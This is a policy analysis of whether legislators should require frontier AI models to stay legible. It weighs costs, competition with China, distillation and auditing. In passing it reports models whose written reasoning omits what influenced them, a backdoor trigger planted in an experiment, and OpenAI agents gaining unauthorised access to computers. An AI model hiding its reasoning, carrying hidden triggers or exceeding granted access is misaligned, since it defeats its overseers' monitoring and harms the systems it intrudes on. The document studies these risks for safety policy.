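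*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models mentioned, in their reasoning, a hint that had been added to a multiple-choice question and had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

DeepSeek-R1 also scored over 98% for both legibility and coverage in Google DeepMind's tests. The results are compatible because following a hint takes little reasoning, while Google DeepMind's problems were hard enough that the model probably had to write out its steps. A legible chain of thought is therefore better evidence of how a model solved a hard problem than of what influenced an easy decision. Many decisions that a law might cover, such as whether to reject a job applicant, may require little reasoning from the model.

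A developer could comply with a badly designed rule by training its model to write clear, reassuring text. The developer would pay for the training, and users would learn less about the model than before. Testers can detect some kinds of misleading text by changing or rewording the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes, but no single test detects every kind.

Simpler internals don't guarantee understanding either. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether explanations of individual weights held for new text. They did for about 10–15% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1% or less in ordinary models. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable explanation, even though these models are very expensive.

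### Cost by kind of requirement

| Requirement | Evidence on cost | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Give reasons for individual decisions | Little cost to lenders, which can keep their existing models | Cost for decisions by language models; how often the reasons are wrong |
| Use only transparent models for tabular data | Often little accuracy lost, sometimes a modest amount | Cost outside credit and similar fields |
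| Keep written reasoning in one language | Slightly lower coding scores in one small model | Cost at the frontier; cost of preventing private shorthand |
| Use a smaller model that reasons for longer | More computation for the same ability | Typical increase; no known way to match the most capable model |
| Avoid reasoning in internal vectors | From no loss of accuracy to almost 20 points in GPT-2 | Cost at the frontier |
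| Make neurons or concepts interpretable | 37% more weights in one small model; layers eight times as wide in another; about 10% less capability in a model with 8 billion weights | Cost at the frontier; how much of the computation people would understand |
| Make the whole model understandable | 100 to 1,000 times the computation in small weight-sparse models, most of whose weights remain unexplained | Whether any frontier model could comply |

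## Would a legibility requirement slow leading developers or protect them?

No government has required frontier developers to keep their models legible, so nobody can observe how such a rule affects competition. People instead argue from how they expect developers and their rivals to respond. Some think a requirement would slow the leading developers, while others expect it to protect them. Still others doubt that it would burden developers much, or think it's too early for one.

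### Efficient designs that rivals could use

A leading developer stays ahead partly by using its computing power more efficiently. If a law forbids it to use a design that reasons in internal vectors, it may need more computing power for the same result, which leaves less for experiments on the next model. A foreign rival can adopt the forbidden design immediately. The ban would therefore affect research as well as sales, whereas a delay before release mostly affects sales.

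House Speaker Mike Johnson made a broader version of this argument in September 2026, saying that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge to China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* warns that if only American developers slowed down, Chinese models would catch up and eventually pass theirs. Neither argument was about legibility, and a moratorium would stop far more development than a ban on one family of designs.

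Chinese developers are short of computing power, which limits what they can do with an efficient design but also gives them a strong reason to adopt one. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* describes China's framework for regulating AI risks as extensive. But China's filing system mostly checks a chatbot's answers, so a model that reasons in a form nobody can read could still pass.

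The burden on American developers would depend on whether the law banned designs or required a result. Safety researchers debate this in the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. Neuralese is a nickname for AI reasoning that people can't read. One contributor would let developers use any design, as long as their monitoring could still catch a model attempting sophisticated sabotage. A developer that learned to read a model's internal vectors could then keep an efficient design that reasons in them.

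Another contributor would also restrict which designs developers can use. A model can be tested only after the developer has paid to train it, which gives the developer a strong incentive to interpret doubtful evidence in its own favour. If the model fails, the developer may have to pay for another expensive training run. Banning certain designs leaves developers fewer options but avoids this problem.

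### Who has the researchers

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, calls the strategy of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture". Sacks thinks Anthropic is using fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models (Fortune, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

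The suspicion that rules protect leading developers fits a legibility requirement better than it fits a safety test. A small company can pay someone else to test its model, but making the model's internals understandable may take specialists throughout development. Amodei writes in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic has made interpretability central to its work since its founding. Legibility can also make every answer more expensive to produce. Salop and Scheffman showed that a dominant firm can profit from a rule that raises costs if its rivals' costs rise sufficiently more than its own.

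However, a rule that protected written reasoning might burden the leaders most. Pachocki and colleagues found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. A start-up whose weaker model still has to write out its steps might comply with no extra effort, while a leading developer might have to hold back its best model. Leaders would gain more from a rule about a model's internals, because they have the research teams to meet it.

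Anthropic hasn't asked for a legibility requirement. Its June 2026 framework, which would exempt small developers, contains no duty to make models interpretable. Karpf, who criticizes Amodei, thinks a race between a few unrestrained companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and he questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, so his criticism isn't a case against regulation.

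### Why a developer may not stay legible alone

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo call the loss of readable reasoning a coordination problem. All developers might benefit if everyone kept their models easy to monitor, but each might abandon legibility for fear of losing to competitors.

Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year with legible models. If one switches to a cheaper, opaque design, it earns $12 billion and the other earns $7 billion. If both switch, competition passes the savings on to customers and each earns $10 billion again, but neither can monitor its models as well as before. Each developer earns more by switching, whatever the other does. A rule that bound both would let them keep legible models without losing money to each other, though their customers would not get the lower prices.

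OpenAI's Astra model, which is harder to monitor than its predecessors, may be an example. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper with Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to measure how easily their models could be monitored and to consider the results before training or releasing them. The paper suggested, for instance, that a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to monitor during training. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Hashim, said that if the reports were true, Astra's design "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

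The case suggests, but doesn't prove, that competition forced OpenAI to use the design. The company says it limited that use. It also has its own reason to keep its models' reasoning legible, because it treats monitoring as a core part of its safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that its models are safe.

Delaney and colleagues think the right response depends on how much developers would lose by staying legible, compared with what society would gain. If the loss is small, companies have little reason to break a voluntary agreement. If it's large, keeping them legible may require a domestic law or an international agreement, with some way to verify compliance. Governments could start building ways to verify compliance now, since these would be useful in either case.

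Recent incidents have made the benefits of legibility easier to see. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, 2026) describes how OpenAI's internal AI agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computers at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. O'Keefe and Winter argue that developers must not pursue more capable AI at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

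A common rule could also block safety improvements. Korbak and colleagues warn that a firm commitment to protect written reasoning in its current form might rule out training methods that supervise the reasoning directly and make models safer. According to draganover, OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond monitoring the chain of thought. If this monitoring keeps losing value, a law could make every developer pay to preserve a safeguard that no longer works well.

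### Customers who want reasons

A legibility requirement would cost developers less if customers paid more for legible models. Amodei wrote in 2025 that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses. He said it can be a legal obstacle in mortgage lending because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. Anthropic planned to use interpretability to "create a unique advantage" in such industries, and he told competitors who disliked this to invest in interpretability too.

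Interpretability might also make faults easier to find. In an experiment Amodei describes, one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with interpretability tools. He doesn't say how much time the tools saved, so the experiment can't show whether they would save developers more than they cost.

*AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about national position. It compares interpretability to biochemistry, which let drug companies understand medicines instead of guessing at them. Researchers have already extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, and taught them to grandmasters.

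Such research requires access to a model's internal calculations. In early 2025, researchers studying reasoning models concentrated on China's DeepSeek-R1 because OpenAI did not give them that access to its own reasoning models. Bau and colleagues feared that this would help China's AI industry overtake America's. They have a stake in the argument, since McGrath co-founded an interpretability start-up and Bau directs a research project that they want the government to fund.

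If customers will pay for legible models, developers have a reason to build them without a law. A mandate would be most useful if buyers couldn't tell a legible model from one that gives plausible but false explanations. A common standard could help buyers choose, much as clinical trials helped doctors choose stents.

Demand for interpretable models so far looks weaker than Amodei's argument suggests. Lenders can already give reasons for decisions made with opaque models, although the reasons may be inaccurate. Anthropic's own sales have grown quickly even though nobody fully understands how its models work internally.

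### Amodei's case for waiting

In the same 2025 essay, Amodei opposed making interpretability compulsory, writing that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He expected researchers to develop a reliable "MRI for AI", a scan that could diagnose problems in advanced models, within 5–10 years. At the time, Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model but thought even a small model might contain a billion.

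Dario Amodei's 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability" proposes that governments require developers to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly. The essay also supports export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of one or two years over China. They could use part of that lead to improve interpretability before they build the most powerful models.

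American states have since passed disclosure laws, but the lead looks less secure. The best Chinese open-weight models trail American ones by only months. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, places US technology controls at a crossroads between strict enforcement and a more transactional approach to China, and predicts something in between. A lead also provides extra time only if companies use it to wait. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei doubted that companies would slow down even within democracies, because AI was worth so much money.

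By June 2026, Amodei had changed his position on regulation and was calling for mandatory testing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the risks were now clear enough to justify rules that go beyond transparency, particularly after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how much frontier models could threaten cybersecurity.

But the June essay didn't call for a legibility requirement. Amodei also warned that rigid safety rules can make a company devote 95% of its compliance effort to work that turns out to matter very little, and said Anthropic had seen this problem in its own voluntary policies. A law that prescribed a particular interpretability method too early could have the same effect.

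In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well developers can look inside it and on whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

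His September plan proposed tighter export controls and a deal with China. LawAI says the deal would require model testing and ban some dangerous uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons. Agreement may be difficult because the Chinese experts Qi quotes see the American debate as an attempt to contain China.

### Paying for the research instead

Governments could fund interpretability research without requiring developers to make their models legible. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, recommends grants, prizes and tax credits, along with joint research by government agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups. Its author fears that without these measures, the United States will have to choose between deploying powerful models it doesn't understand and falling behind.

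FAS also suggests that government agencies favor more interpretable models when they buy AI. An agency could put a dollar value on the risk of using an opaque model and add it to the model's price. If that value were $2 million, an interpretable model priced at $11 million would beat an opaque one priced at $10 million.

Public research could lower the cost of making models legible for all developers, including start-ups that can't afford their own research teams. It wouldn't solve the coordination problem unless legible designs became about as cheap as opaque ones. The purchasing preference would give developers a more direct incentive, but only those that sell to the government. FAS accepts that nobody yet has a good way to rank models by interpretability, so agencies would have trouble applying the preference.

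### A small open copy of each model

*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring developers to publish a small analog of each frontier model one to three months after the frontier model's release. The analog would have 0.5–5% as many weights, train on the same data as the frontier model and then learn from its outputs. Outsiders could download the analog, study its internals and develop safety methods for the developer to use on the frontier model.

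Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden trigger that made a model with 0.5 billion weights misbehave, then found a change to its internal calculations that suppressed the behaviour. When the researchers adapted the change for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, the trigger went from working almost every time in those models to working less than 5% of the time. However, the largest model was only six times the size of the smallest, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its smaller analog. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models.

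Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. This is probably too low, because with the same data, the computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to a model's size. An analog could therefore cost 0.5–5% of the original run, or $1.5–15 million for a $300 million model. They expect shared data and equipment to reduce the cost, but a leading developer could afford even $15 million.

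Losing commercial secrets might matter more. The analog of a two-trillion-weight model would have 10–100 billion weights, and competitors could probably use one near the top of that range in their own products. Upadhyay and colleagues propose limiting what analogs can do, and they note that Meta reported no measurable loss of sales from publishing its Llama models. But Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it had less to lose than a company that sells access to its models. The mandate would probably help start-ups catch up with the leaders, but foreign rivals could download the analogs too.

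### Showing reasoning to the public or to an auditor

A duty to publish a model's reasoning could help rivals even if the developer kept every weight secret. A rival can distil a leading model by sending it many questions, recording its replies and training another model to predict them one token at a time. The answer to a maths problem may be only three tokens long, while the reasoning behind it may run to 2,000. A rival that sees the reasoning can train its model on the steps as well as the answer.

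DeepSeek showed this with its own models in January 2025. It trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples generated with R1, most of which included reasoning, and the smaller models became much better at maths.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

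It is unclear how much published reasoning would help Chinese developers. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese developers apparently learned a lot from American models even though the leading American developers gave outsiders only partial access to raw reasoning. Fuller access would probably help them more. It would also help American start-ups, as far as the leading developers' terms allowed.

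Requiring developers to show reasoning to an auditor needn't help rivals train their own models. An auditor might read a few thousand examples on the developer's computers and leave without copies, so a rival would have little to train on. Anthropic's framework would give outside evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and unredacted safety reports, but forbid them to copy, keep or disclose confidential information. Because an auditor could still be hacked, the framework would also require security to match the sensitivity of the access. It would give developers a channel for reporting distillation attacks to the government and to each other.

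Researchers could study a model's internals under similar protection. Bau's project, the National Deep Inference Fabric, lets them run experiments inside a secure system that holds the model. The developer keeps control of the weights and can limit how much data researchers take away.

Korbak and colleagues give another reason to be careful about showing raw reasoning to users. If embarrassing passages could lead to bad publicity or lawsuits, developers would be under pressure to train their models to write reasoning that looks safe, which could make it less informative. But keeping the reasoning private would stop customers and independent researchers from checking it, so they would have to trust the auditor.

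### When each argument holds

The effect on national position depends on how much legibility costs and whether foreign rivals face the same rule. Epoch AI estimates that AI costs fall 13-fold a year, which can be used to roughly convert the cost of legibility into lost time. If legibility made a given level of performance 10% more expensive, it would cancel out about two weeks of progress. Doubling the cost would cancel out about three months, and a tenfold increase almost eleven months.

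The table assumes that American developers start with a six-month lead.

| Legibility cost | Foreign rivals face the same rule | Foreign rivals are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Low: 10% more | Lead stays at six months; progress slips by two weeks | Lead falls to about five and a half months |
| High: ten times as much | Lead stays at six months; progress slips by almost eleven months | Rivals move about five months ahead |

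If compliance costs little and rivals face the same rule, developers have little to fear from a mandate. A voluntary agreement might be enough, and a modest increase in sales to regulated industries could cover the expense. If compliance costs little but rivals are exempt, the argument that a mandate would lose the country's lead is still weak, unless the law makes developers publish their models' reasoning. Rivals could then train their own models on that reasoning, a practice called distillation, which could reduce the developers' lead more than the extra computation would.

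The coordination argument is strongest if the cost is high and the rule binds every developer. No developer would accept a tenfold cost increase alone, but a common rule would leave their relative positions much the same. Users would still wait almost a year longer for each improvement, so the safety benefits would have to be large to justify the rule.

If the rule is very burdensome and foreign rivals are exempt, American developers would probably lose their lead. Amodei's 2025 case for waiting is then the most persuasive, because public funding and disclosure can continue while researchers look for less burdensome methods. Export controls could offset the damage, but in this example they would need to add about five months to the lead just to keep American developers level with their rivals.

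Whether the rule protects leading developers from American start-ups depends largely on the kind of cost it imposes. Extra computation raises each company's expenses roughly in proportion to its use of AI, but a team of interpretability specialists costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. A rule that required such a team would therefore protect the leaders, unless it exempted small developers or public research gave them tools they could use without specialists.

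The cost could also change after the law takes effect. Preserving written reasoning could become more expensive each year as base models improve, while better interpretability tools could make other kinds of legibility cheaper. Legislators could allow for both changes by requiring regular reviews and letting developers switch to a cheaper method once an auditor confirms that it works at least as well.
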